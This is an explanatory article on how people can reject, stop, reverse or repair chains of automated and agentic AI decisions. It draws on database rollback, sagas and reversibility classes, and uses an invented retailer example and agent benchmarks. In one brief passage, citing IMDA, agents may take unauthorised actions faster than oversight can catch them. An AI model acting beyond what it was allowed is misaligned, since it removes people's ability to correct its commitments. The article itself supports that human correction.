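# Human override of chained autonomous AI decisions

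## What does it mean to override an AI decision that later decisions depend on?

An override is any human act that replaces the outcome of an automated decision. In the simplest case, a bank's model estimates that a loan applicant will probably default and recommends refusal. A clerk reads the file, notices that the model has counted a repaid debt as outstanding, and grants the loan. The recommendation never takes effect, nobody outside the bank hears of it, and the clerk has one record to correct.

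*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The clerk reviews the recommendation before the decision is made, so an error the clerk catches goes no further. But software can also decide and execute by itself, then base its next decision on the result. In that case, the clerk's kind of override doesn't cover everything that may need correcting.

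A chain is a series of automated decisions in which at least one output becomes the input of a later decision. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the simplest form, a line of AI agents in which "each agent's output becomes the next agent's input". Some or all steps in a chain can work without AI. Trading programs and benefit systems that follow fixed rules also form chains.

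An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as file systems, browsers or payment services. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude developer Anthropic, describes an agent that files expenses after a business trip. It transcribes each receipt, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the claim. A single agent can therefore be a chain of decisions, since an amount it misreads on a receipt ends up in the claim. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single model call with no outside action as the limiting case of an agent.

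The harness is the software around the model that runs its steps, calls its tools and keeps its records. *Harness Engineering* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, with the harness being everything except the model. The phrase "harness engineering" dates from February 2026, and usage varies. Anthropic uses "harness" more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails, and counts tools separately. The broad sense is more useful for discussing override, because a person halts an agent through the harness, and anyone who later needs to know which messages went out has to check the harness's records.

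### A retailer's chain

Suppose a retailer has automated the supply of one product. A forecasting model predicts that customers will buy 6,000 units, but true demand is 1,000. An ordering agent orders 6,000 units based on the forecast, and a freight agent reads the order and books space with a carrier. Two other programs read both the order and the booking. One cuts the price so that the large delivery will sell, and the other buys advertising timed to the delivery date. Only the forecast is wrong in itself, since every later step is a sensible response to the figures it received.

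The retailer is invented, but regulators are familiar with the mechanism. IMDA illustrates cascading errors with a similar case, in which a false inventory figure leads later steps to reorder far too much or too little. *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026), in the trade publication Modern Retail, reports that some retailers are starting to use AI for parts of such a chain, to decide what to order and to negotiate with suppliers. Most of the vendors interviewed keep a person involved. One of them, Duvo.ai, answers suppliers' price proposals automatically but calls in the retailer's staff when a supplier gets angry or rejects too many offers. The invented retailer goes further and assigns nobody to any of the five steps.

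A person's remaining options depend on which effects have become commitments. A commitment is an effect that someone or something outside the chain can already rely on, such as a signed order or a sent message. A purchase order in a drafts folder is not yet a commitment, but it becomes one when the supplier accepts it.

### Four forms of override

A person can override a chain in four ways:

- Rejecting an output beforehand means refusing it before it takes effect, as the loan clerk did.
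- A stop prevents further steps but does not undo earlier ones.
- A reversal removes or offsets effects that the chain has already produced.
- A repair leaves an effect standing and limits the harm that follows from it.

On Monday morning, the retailer's forecast is in the planning database, and the ordering agent has drafted the order but not sent it. By Thursday, the supplier has accepted the order, the carrier has reserved the space, and some customers have already bought at the lower price on the website. The advertising program has prepared its purchase but not placed it.

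| | Monday: order drafted | Thursday: order, freight and price in effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reject beforehand | The buyer refuses the draft and orders 1,000 units instead. | Only the advertising purchase can still be refused. |
| Stop | No order goes out, not even for the 1,000 units the shop needs. | No advertising purchase follows. The order, the booking and the price stay as they are. |
| Reverse | The buyer deletes the draft and corrects the forecast. | Staff restore the old price, and ask the supplier to reduce the order and the carrier to release the space. Either may decline. |
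| Repair | There is nothing to repair. | The retailer stores or resells up to 5,000 surplus units. |

On Monday the first row is nearly enough, but a buyer who refuses the draft order without changing the forecast will find the same order in the drafts folder after the next run. On Thursday the staff probably need all four forms, and the sequence matters. If they restore the old price before they stop the chain, the pricing program may cut it again because the order it reads is still for 6,000 units.

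Other works divide the same acts differently. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as returning to an earlier saved state and compensating for whatever has already taken effect. For the retailer, restoring the old price in the database would be the return, and sending the carrier a cancellation notice would be the compensation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "intervention" for a wider range of acts, from correcting one output or halting a process to retraining the system. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the European Union's AI Act lists the abilities to intervene, reverse, override and disregard, so it treats "override" as one of several acts rather than a general term for all of them.

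### In, on and over the loop

Discussions of human control usually describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which the system takes in information and acts. A person is in the loop when the system cannot produce its decision without their input, usually an approval. A person is on the loop when the system runs by default while they watch and can step in. A person is over the loop when they set the objectives and limits and review overall results instead of individual decisions.

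Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that describing people as "in" or "on" the loop hides the important distinction, which is causal. A decision takes effect only if the person in the loop approves it, whereas the person on the loop can stop a decision that would otherwise take effect. Their clearest example compares an approval requirement with a veto window, which are adjacent on a standard scale of automation levels and can look almost identical on a screen. If the retailer's buyer is at lunch, an order that needs approval stays in the drafts folder, but one with a thirty-minute veto window goes out when the window closes.

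One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car whose driver must confirm each lane change, can overrule the route, and can adjust in advance how readily the emergency brake triggers. The retailer's buyer might likewise approve every large order, monitor freight bookings, and set a monthly ceiling for advertising. A description of a chain as having "a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the step, because a buyer who approves the order has not also approved the price cut.

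The terms also vary between communities. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces them to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In machine learning, the "human in the loop" may be someone who labels training examples and never sees a live decision. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) follows EU terminology from 2019, in which the nearest equivalent to "over the loop" is "human-in-command". Baum and Laux have no separate category for this role and treat setting limits in advance as one way of being on the loop.

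This vocabulary mostly describes a person's role before an output takes effect, which leaves a gap for chained decisions. In Baum and Laux's scheme, someone who reviews decisions after they have taken effect can change how the system behaves next time, but not the decisions already made. The vocabulary covers rejecting and stopping well, but it has almost no terms for what the retailer's staff have to do on Thursday.

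### How a chain differs from a single decision

The loan clerk had to correct one record, but the retailer's staff have to deal with a forecast, an order, a freight booking, a price and several sales. The corrections also affect each other. Once the supplier agrees to send 1,000 units, a freight booking for 6,000 no longer matches the shipment. Staff also have to find all the effects first. That is easy with five steps and one product, but *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found that the vast majority of the systems it covered cannot list the decisions that relied on a record later found to be bad.

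Some of those effects now matter to other people. The supplier may have bought materials, and the carrier may have turned away another customer. IMDA notes that a change becomes hard to reverse once it triggers obligations such as a contract or a sale. It contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can reschedule them, with one that emails outside parties. The bank's wrong recommendation, however, had not reached anyone outside the bank.

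The error is also harder to see at later steps. The clerk could compare the recommendation with the applicant's file. An employee who checks the freight booking compares it with the order, finds 6,000 units in both, and reasonably approves it. The error came from the forecast, which is not on that employee's screen. Even careful checks of each step against the one before it would miss the error.

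The loan application waits until the clerk gets to it, but a chain with no approval requirement keeps going. A person can easily correct an error only before the first commitment that follows it, even if noticing the error takes longer than that. IMDA warns that agents can make decisions too fast for oversight to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. Darapaneni and colleagues call the obvious remedy, approval of every action, impossible by construction for an agent that plans and acts across a long task.

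Overriding a decision also requires the authority to do so. The clerk had that authority over the loan. In the retailer's chain, the buyer can cancel a draft order, but the marketing department may control the price, and the accepted order and the booked space depend partly on two other companies. A buyer who spots the error on Thursday knows how to correct all of it but has the authority to correct perhaps a third. Gaube and colleagues list authority as a precondition for any successful intervention, along with an action that is available and workable at that moment.

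Even a single decision can be irreversible. If the clerk had let the refusal through, the applicant might have lost a house to another buyer, and a later letter of approval would not have brought it back. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) points out that everyone who read a public message may still know what it said after it is deleted. A long chain can be easy to undo if nothing has left a private workspace. If an agent makes two hundred wrong edits in its own copy of a folder, each building on the last, its user can discard the copy. Similarly, if the retailer ran its five programs on a planning copy of its database, with no connection to the supplier, the carrier or the website, the same wrong forecast and the decisions that followed from it would take a minute to correct.

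A longer chain has more opportunities for an irreversible action, but length alone is not the problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify almost a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models, and judged only 0.8 percent to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of fifty calls would contain at least one irreversible call about a third of the time if such calls were distributed randomly, which they surely are not. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent can often work for a long time on files that nobody else is using, while a customer-service agent may send an email in every task.

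The figure also has limited use for chains because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the study looked at each call in isolation and could not reconstruct how calls combine into longer sequences. Such a test would presumably count writing "6,000" into a planning database as reversible. It is reversible on Monday, but if someone corrects the number on Thursday, the supplier will still be preparing 6,000 units.

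## Which steps in a chain can be undone?

On Thursday, the retailer's staff can correct the forecast by themselves, but not the accepted order. Anyone who plans a reversal first has to identify which of the chain's effects they can undo by themselves.

### Four kinds of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, separate two things that change while an agent works. One is the agent's own context, the running text of instructions, reasoning and tool results, which software can always cut back to an earlier point. The other is the state of the world outside, and there the prospects depend on the action. They sort actions into four classes:

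- An idempotent action changes nothing in the world. Reading a file and querying a database are examples.
- A reversible action has an exact inverse. If *a* is the action and *a*⁻¹ the inverse, then performing *a* followed by *a*⁻¹ is the same as doing nothing. An agent that has created a file can delete it.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state. An agent can cancel a booked ticket for a fee, or send a correction after a mistaken email.
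- An irreversible action has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of the only copy of some data.

The name of the first class, "idempotent", is a little misleading. In mathematics, an operation is idempotent if performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once. Setting a price to nine dollars is idempotent in this sense, even though it can change the price. Zhai and colleagues also require that the action leave the world unchanged, and this requirement is the one that matters for reversal.

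The retailer's chain contains all four classes, if the advertising runs before anyone intervenes:

| Step | Class | How staff could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The forecasting model reads past sales | Changes nothing | There is nothing to undo. |
| The model writes 6,000 into the planning database | Reversible | Write the previous figure back. |
| The ordering agent drafts the order | Reversible | Delete the draft. |
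| The supplier accepts the order | Compensable | Negotiate a reduction or cancellation. |
| The freight agent books space | Compensable | Release the space, perhaps for a fee. |
| The pricing program cuts the price in the database | Reversible | Write the old price back. |
| Customers buy at the lower price | Compensable | Cancel the sales and offer vouchers, or accept the loss. |
| The advertisements run | Irreversible | A correction would reach only some of the same people. |

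The chain is harder to undo than it looks. Only the last row is irreversible by these definitions, but "compensable" covers everything from a free cancellation to a negotiation that the retailer loses. If the supplier has already made the goods and refuses to reduce the order, the retailer has no way to compensate for that step, and it becomes irreversible.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) uses a similar division for agents that operate ordinary programs through the screen. Clearing a draft text field is reversible, sending a mistaken notification is compensatable with a cancellation message, and deleting an account's archives is irreversible. The system it describes shows the user a preview before a rollback and marks the effects it cannot compensate for automatically, so that users don't mistake a partial undo for a complete one.

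### Output commit: a system can restore only itself

Designers of fault-tolerant computers met this problem decades before anyone built AI agents. In their systems, programs exchange messages and regularly save their states, so that a program can restart from a saved state after a crash. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) explains that if a program returns to a moment before it sent a message, the recipient must return to a moment before the message arrived. Otherwise, the recipient would hold a message that the sender, in its restored state, has not yet sent.

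That is tedious but possible inside one system. The retailer could return all five of its programs to their Monday state together. But the outside world has no saved state to return to. Elnozahy and colleagues point out that a printer cannot undo a printed character and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has paid out. Before a system releases any output, it must therefore make sure that it can later recover the state from which it sent that output, even if something fails. Computer scientists call this the output commit problem.

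Suppose a cash machine pays out 200 dollars, crashes, and restarts from a state saved before the withdrawal. The account shows the old balance, although the customer has the money. The standard remedy is to store a durable record of the withdrawal before paying, so that the balance is still correct after a crash.

That remedy was meant for crashes and only partly helps in an override. It keeps a system from losing track of a correct output. In the retailer's case, the records are intact but the order itself was wrong. Staff can use the records to find the order, but only a new action towards the supplier will change it.

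Modern agents have the same limitation. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a method for restoring an agent's context and working files to a saved state. This deletes files created since the save and reverts changed ones, but it cannot unsend an email. *ACRFence* (2026) identifies this limitation as a case of the output commit problem.

Restoring an agent can add to the damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a restored agent may send a slightly different version of an earlier request, which the server then treats as new. If the retailer returned only its ordering agent to Monday's state, the agent would have no record of the accepted order. It might order again in different words, and the supplier would then have 12,000 units to deliver. Most published designs don't address this problem, since *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism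 of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it coded.

### Sagas and compensation

A long database transaction holds resources until it finishes, so shorter transactions have to wait. To reduce these delays, *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting the long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, and letting other work run in between. The database system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions amend the effects of the steps that did.

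Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for developers of cloud software, illustrates the idea with a travel website. Suppose a customer wants three flights and a hotel room:

1. The website books the three flights. With each booking it records how to cancel it.
2. The hotel has no room. Microsoft advises against cancelling the flights automatically at this point, because the customer may accept another hotel and should make that decision.
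3. The customer gives up on the trip. The website looks up its records and sends a cancellation to each airline. It can send them in parallel, and they need not follow the reverse order of the bookings.
4. Two airlines confirm. One of them refunds only part of the fare, as its rules allow.
5. The third airline's system does not answer. The website cannot tell whether the cancellation failed or only the reply went missing, so it tries again. That is safe only if cancelling the same booking twice has no further effect, which is why Microsoft recommends idempotent commands (in the ordinary mathematical sense).
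6. After repeated failures, the system moves the cancellation to a "dead-letter queue", a holding area for messages it could not process, and alerts the staff. Someone then has to sort the matter out with the airline.

Until that happens, the customer holds a ticket for one leg of a trip that no longer exists. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) therefore requires that a compensation finish once it has begun. If the computer crashes halfway through, it should resume the compensation rather than undo it.

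Even a successful compensation may leave the system in a different state than if the mistake had never happened. Korth and colleagues give the example of a 100-seat flight with 95 seats reserved and ten requests already rejected. A customer reserves the last five seats, the system rejects a second customer who wants three, and the first customer then cancels. The flight again has 95 reservations, but there have now been eleven rejections. Without the first customer, it would have had 98 reservations and ten rejections.

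Let *S* be the starting state, *X*(*S*) the state after the original transaction, the later transactions that depended on it and the compensation, and *Y*(*S*) the state after the later transactions alone. Korth and colleagues call the compensation sound if *X*(*S*) = *Y*(*S*). The flight example fails this test. Korth and colleagues still consider its result intuitively acceptable, though the second customer might disagree.

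If no other transaction has read a transaction's result, compensating for it amounts to a plain undo. Soundness is also easy to achieve when the order of operations makes no difference. For example, if an error adds 6,000 units to a stock record, the tills subtract 40 for sales, and staff then subtract the 6,000, the record is right. Soundness is much harder to achieve once a program has made a choice based on the wrong number, as the retailer's pricing program did.

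Korth and colleagues also want compensation to leave the effects of later transactions intact. That works for a shop that wants to take back one customer's purchase without disturbing anyone else's. It works less well for the retailer, whose freight booking and price cut exist only because of the wrong order. The same problem arises in their own example of returned goods, where the original sale may have led the shop to reorder from its supplier, and whether to cancel that order is a matter of policy.

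A saga can also contain a step after which it is not supposed to be reversed, which Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the pivot. Once the pivot succeeds, the system no longer compensates for earlier steps and instead retries the remaining ones until they are complete. This is sensible if the pivot was correct. But if a person later discovers that the saga was based on a wrong figure, the software will still be trying to finish it, and the person has to stop the software before reversing anything.

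### Three conditions and five classes

Waghmare and Sufi set out three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent restoring it must already have the power to write it back without anyone else's help. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change may satisfy only the first condition.

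They derive five classes from these conditions and apply the classes to a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers. The servers use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software.

| Class | Criterion | Tools in the registry |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes no outside state. | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold. | 31 (5.8%) |
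| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost. | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a human, an outside process or unbounded effort. Changes to access rights belong here. | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses information, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate. | 115 (21.5%) |

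Of the 203 tools that change anything, more than half are in R4, and only 49 have a label that means their effects can be exactly reversed or compensated for at a bounded cost. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's finding that 0.8 percent of agents' tool calls were irreversible, because Anthropic counted calls, whereas the registry counts available tools, including those that agents seldom use. The registry's ratings are also deliberately cautious, since it generally classes a tool by its broadest possible effect.

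The two studies may also mean different things by "irreversible". Waghmare and Sufi clearly use the word differently from Zhai and colleagues, who class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if someone can delete the message later. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong delivery date, but not if it contained another customer's medical records. For overriding a chain, the useful distinction is probably between harm from what the recipient will do next, which a correction can still change, and harm from what the recipient now knows.

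The labels are drafts written with the help of AI. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. The ratings matched the draft labels for only 75 tools, and were higher for 67 and lower for six. The review was not independent, because Sufi is a co-author and most of the ratings were AI proposals that Sufi approved in batches.

The review's ratings mostly matched the labels for tools that change nothing (R0) and tools whose effects nobody can undo (R4), agreeing in 58 of 68 cases. For the three classes in between, which label effects as recoverable, the ratings matched in only 17 of 80 cases, and only one of the 31 tools labelled R1 kept that label. A person planning a reversal would rely on the labels for these three classes.

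Part of the disagreement arises because it is unclear which effects of an action count. If an agent edits a shared document and the software automatically notifies its readers, the registry's class depends only on whether someone can restore the document. A reviewer who counts the notifications will choose a higher class.

### Restoring an old copy can erase new work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested recovery directly. In their first experiment, an agent's tool edited a text file, and in some cases another writer then made a legitimate change to the same file. They compared three ways of removing the agent's edit. The simplest restores the whole file from a copy saved before the edit. A more careful method does this only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third, a three-way merge, uses the saved copy to work out what the agent changed and tries to remove only that.

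| Later change by someone else | Put back the old file | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| In a separate paragraph | Erases the later work | Leaves the file for a person | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later work |
| On the same line | Erases the later work | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

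Each result was the same for all four versions of the test file. When no saved copy was available, the system withheld the agent's edit.

The second set of experiments used Git, which programmers use to record successive versions of their files, and SQLite, a small database program. In Git, each recorded set of changes is a commit. The standard undo command worked for an ordinary commit by the agent. But the command removes only the newest commit from the history, so when a contributor had added a commit after the agent's, it removed the contributor's and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file survived on disk. When the agent had committed partway through merging two lines of work, the same command restored the files but lost the markers that recorded the unfinished merge.

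The agent created a table in an SQLite database, and the researchers undid this by deleting the table. This also deleted any rows someone had added in the meantime. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a comparison with the starting state would have indicated complete success. A guard that checked for later changes blocked the deletion and saved the added rows.

These were small tests on made-up data. Each Git and SQLite scenario had only two versions, and the other changes always came after the agent's, never at the same time. The researchers chose the cases to test particular claims, so the results don't measure how often recovery fails in ordinary use. The central finding hardly depends on that rate, though, because an old copy cannot contain work done after it was made. If the retailer's staff restored Monday's planning database on Thursday, they would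 correct one forecast and lose three days of entries for every other product.

### Why the same action can change class

The simplest reason is permission. If the marketing department controls the website's prices, its manager can reverse the price cut alone, but the same cut is in R3 for the buyer.

Whether a step can be undone depends just as much on whether anyone saved a copy of the old data. The registry labels SQLite's general tool for changing data R4, because each change takes effect at once and a later rollback command has nothing to cancel. But when the researchers had saved the old values, they could restore them, even after someone had changed a different row. If someone had since changed the same row, the researchers' conditional update left the newer value in place. The label was reasonable for the tool by itself, but too pessimistic for a system that saves the old values first.

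Even closing a browser tab can be fully undone only in some cases. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. An unsaved draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers. The test setups differed in other ways, so the browser may not be the only cause of the different results.

Neither permission nor a copy can remove what outside observers have seen. If the pricing program cuts the price at three in the morning and the manager restores it before anyone visits the website, all three conditions for undoing the cut hold. By Thursday, however, customers have bought at the lower price. A rival shop may also have matched it, and restoring the retailer's old price would not make the rival raise its own.

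## How does the cost of reversal grow along a chain?

Undoing one step of a chain usually means dealing with the later steps that relied on it. This gets harder as more steps use the wrong output and as more of those steps become commitments.

### Cascading rollback

A database transaction is a group of reads and writes that should take effect completely or not at all. If a transaction fails halfway, the database removes everything that transaction wrote. *Concurrency Control and Recovery in Database Systems* (Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman, 1987) explains that this may not be enough, because other transactions may already have read the removed values. The database must abort those as well, and then any that read from them. The book calls this a cascading abort, and other textbooks call it cascading rollback.

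A lecture slide, University at Buffalo's *Schedule 12*, shows the pattern with three transactions. With invented figures, it might run as follows in a warehouse database that records 100 units of a product:

1. Transaction T10 records a delivery and changes the figure to 600, but has not finished.
2. T11 reads 600, reserves 50 units for a customer and writes 550.
3. T12 reads 550 and starts to compile a stock report.
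4. T10 fails.

T11 used a figure that the database now has to withdraw, and T12 used T11's result. The database rolls back all three transactions, restores the old figure of 100 from its log, and can then run T11 and T12 again. *Fundamentals of Database Systems* (Elmasri and Navathe, 2000) gives an example in which one transaction changes an item from 15 to 12 and another changes it from 12 to 18. The log holds the old and new values for each write, so the database can go back from 18 to 12 and then to 15.

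Now suppose that T11 had already committed, meaning that the database had guaranteed its effects would last. When T10 fails, the database can either leave T11 in place, although it acted on a withdrawn figure, or break the guarantee. Bernstein and colleagues avoid this choice by delaying T11's commit until T10 has committed. A stricter rule prevents cascades altogether by allowing transactions to read only committed values. In practice, designers build databases to avoid cascades, because tracking them takes a lot of record-keeping and a single failure could abort any number of other transactions.

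These rules protect against transactions that fail, but not against transactions that finish with a wrong answer. The retailer's forecasting model saved its figure normally, so the ordering agent read a committed value and the database will not roll anything back. Staff who discover the error on Thursday face the situation the rules were designed to prevent, in which committed steps depend on a wrong value.

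### The domino effect

When programs exchange messages in both directions, a rollback can spread back to the program where it began and force that program to roll back further. Elnozahy and colleagues call the spread of a rollback from one program to another "rollback propagation". If it goes all the way back to the start of the work, it is called the "domino effect".

Suppose the retailer's ordering agent and pricing program both start at 8:00 and save their states independently. The ordering agent saves at 9:00 and 11:00, and the pricing program at 10:00 and 12:00. The pricing program sends the ordering agent a message at 8:30 and 10:30, and the ordering agent sends one back at 9:30 and 11:30. At 12:15 the ordering agent crashes.

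| Program that goes back | Saved state | Message it has now not sent | Saved state that this makes unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering agent | 11:00 | 11:30 | Pricing program, 12:00 |
| Pricing program | 10:00 | 10:30 | Ordering agent, 11:00 |
| Ordering agent | 9:00 | 9:30 | Pricing program, 10:00 |
| Pricing program | 8:00 (start) | 8:30 | Ordering agent, 9:00 |
| Ordering agent | 8:00 (start) | None | None |

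The two programs have four saved states between them but can use none, because each state records receiving a message that the other program, after its own rollback, has not yet sent. If they had saved together at noon, they would have lost fifteen minutes of work. Coordinated saving prevents this domino effect, but the system must then complete a joint save before it can release any output.

Elnozahy and colleagues also describe systems that log every incoming event and replay the log after a crash. Replay also avoids the domino effect, but it does little to correct a wrong decision, because an exact replay reproduces the wrong forecast.

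The retailer's chain contains a loop of this kind if next week's forecast uses this week's sales. The price cut raises sales, the forecasting model treats the higher figure as normal demand, and the ordering agent buys more. Staff who correct the original forecast must also adjust the sales history and replace any forecasts based on it.

### Finding the downstream decisions

Elnozahy and colleagues work out which saved states a failure has invalidated by drawing each state as a point, with an arrow from one point to another wherever the second depends on the first. They mark the points that the failure has directly invalidated, then everything the arrows lead to from there. The same procedure finds the decisions that depend on a wrong output. In the retailer's chain, an arrow leads from the forecast to the order, and another from the order to the freight booking. The order and the booking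 each have arrows to both the price cut and the advertising.

The number of downstream decisions depends heavily on branching. If each output feeds one later decision, five levels contain five decisions. If each output feeds two others, five levels contain 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62. In general, if each output feeds *b* others, *L* levels contain *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᴸ decisions. A sixth level adds one decision to the unbranched chain and 64 to the branching one, so detecting an error one level later roughly doubles the number of decisions to examine in the branching chain. Real chains usually grow more slowly because several branches often feed the same decision. For example, the retailer's pricing program uses both the order and the booking, but its price cut counts only once.

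A simpler approach treats everything after the error as affected. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for repairing failed agent runs, models each step as dependent on all earlier ones, so correcting a step means re-running every step after it. This is safe, but it needlessly repeats any unrelated work the agent did after the error.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, that "occurring later is not evidence of contamination". Their method repairs agents that have acted on a faulty stored memory. It traces the error only through recorded uses, such as a claim that cites a memory or a tool call that carries out a plan. It also keeps an affected step if a source untouched by the error supports it. For example, if the retailer had planned the same advertising for its annual sale anyway, the advertising could stay.

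That test of support is lenient because a plan that sets both a destination and a budget survives if one sound source supports the destination, even if the budget came from the faulty memory.

Wang and colleagues tested selective tracing on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support. It re-ran only 12.3 percent of the steps and produced a correct answer in 85.3 percent of cases. A broader repair re-ran 75.5 percent of the steps, needed about four times as many model calls, and initially did about as well, with 84.0 percent correct. But when the researchers asked the repaired agents the last question again, the error returned in 26.6 percent of the recovered cases after selective tracing and in only 7.1 percent after the broader repair. Selective tracing therefore needs fewer model calls partly because it leaves some errors that return later.

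This kind of tracing requires a program to have recorded every use of an output, and perhaps few systems do. *DeepRewind* (2026) applies the principle to research agents and attributes it to programs from the 1970s that stored the justification for each belief and withdrew assumptions that turned out to be inconsistent.

Some dependencies pass through people and leave no record. Bernstein and colleagues describe a user who reads one transaction's output on a screen and uses it to decide what to enter into another. The database cannot detect that the two transactions are connected. Likewise, if the retailer's warehouse manager sees 6,000 units on a screen and hires temporary workers by telephone, no search of the chain's records will find that decision.

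### Adaptation cost and the earliest conflict

Zhai and colleagues give a formula for the cost of changing course. Suppose an agent has taken *n* steps when its user changes the instructions. The agent keeps the first *k* steps and abandons the rest. The adaptation cost is then

*C*(compensation) + *C*(discarded work).

The first term covers the actions that undo or offset the effects of the abandoned steps, and the second covers the effort that went into those steps. If an agent has booked a flight that the user no longer wants, the cancellation fee counts toward the first term, and the time spent comparing flights counts toward the second.

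Their rule is to return to the point just before the earliest commitment that conflicts with the new instruction. "Commitment" here means an action that the agent cannot exactly undo, which covers their compensable and irreversible classes. They make three assumptions:

- The steps that the agent keeps are acceptable if, and only if, every commitment among them is compatible with the new instruction.
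- Abandoning more steps never lowers the cost of compensation.
- Abandoning more steps never lowers the amount of discarded work.

Let step *i* be the earliest conflicting commitment. The proof is short:

1. If the agent keeps step *i*, it keeps a conflict. So *k* can be at most *i* − 1.
2. Every *k* from 0 to *i* − 1 is acceptable, because there is no conflicting commitment before step *i*.
3. A *k* smaller than *i* − 1 means abandoning the same steps and some additional ones. By the second and third assumptions, neither part of the cost can fall.
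4. So no acceptable choice costs less than *k* = *i* − 1.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that this is the only point with the lowest reversal cost. Their stated assumptions also allow ties, but the point the rule selects is never worse than an earlier return point.

In one test, an agent plans a company event. Its first eight steps are searches and drafts, and in the ninth it sends out a proposal for an indoor dinner. The user then asks for an outdoor barbecue. Under the rule, the agent keeps the eight steps, compensates for the proposal and plans again from there.

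### The StreamBench test

The event is one of three tasks in StreamBench, the researchers' benchmark, along with arranging a trip and publishing a report. Each task has 13 to 15 steps and uses simulated tools. The main experiment compared seven ways of responding to a changed instruction, with 144 runs of each, using DeepSeek-V3, a language model from December 2024. A separate copy of a DeepSeek model scored the results from 1 to 5. The table shows results for five of the seven methods.

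| Response to the change | Quality | Wasted steps per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the change from the start (an ideal case) | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Return to just before the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Continue under the new instruction, undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

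A full restart wasted 14.6 times as many steps as the rule, and the difference in quality was not statistically significant. However, the rule used more tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) than the restart, so it did not save computation.

The ratio of 14.6 also depends heavily on timing. The change always arrived immediately after the agent's first commitment and always contradicted it, so the rule rarely discarded more than one step. A further simulation varied the timing, using a scripted stand-in for the language model. When the change came just after the first commitment, the restart wasted about eleven times as many steps as the rule (5.33 against 0.49). When it came after all the commitments, the restart wasted less than four times as many (7.67 against 2.10). People often override a chain late, so the smaller ratio is probably more relevant.

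In 300 runs with another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the user (2.08), while the restart scored 2.48. The agent has to make a sensible new plan after it rolls back, and weaker models often failed to do so. Current models are much stronger, so these quality scores may not apply to them. The number of wasted steps hardly varied between models because it depends mainly on the rule and the timing.

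### When the cause is an error

The retailer's wrong forecast differs from a changed instruction in two ways. A user who changes an instruction knows what has changed, and the agent's earlier steps were right when it took them.

The rule selects the earliest conflicting *commitment*, which here is the accepted order. The forecast is not a commitment because staff can overwrite it. If the chain returned to just before the order, it would still have the forecast of 6,000 units and would place the same order again. Zhai and colleagues expect the model that checks for conflicts to detect when harmless-looking steps matter, but their algorithm runs that check only on commitments. After an error, the return point has to be before the error, even if the faulty step is easy to undo.

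Someone must first find that step. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested automatic methods for finding the earliest step whose correction would have made a failed run succeed, using logs from teams of agents. Their own method was the most accurate. It found the exact step in 32.8 percent of 58 logs from a hand-built system and 50 percent of 126 logs from automatically assembled teams. It identified the right agent in 74.1 and 66.7 percent of cases, respectively. These results used GPT-4o, an older model, but three newer open-weight models did worse at finding the step.

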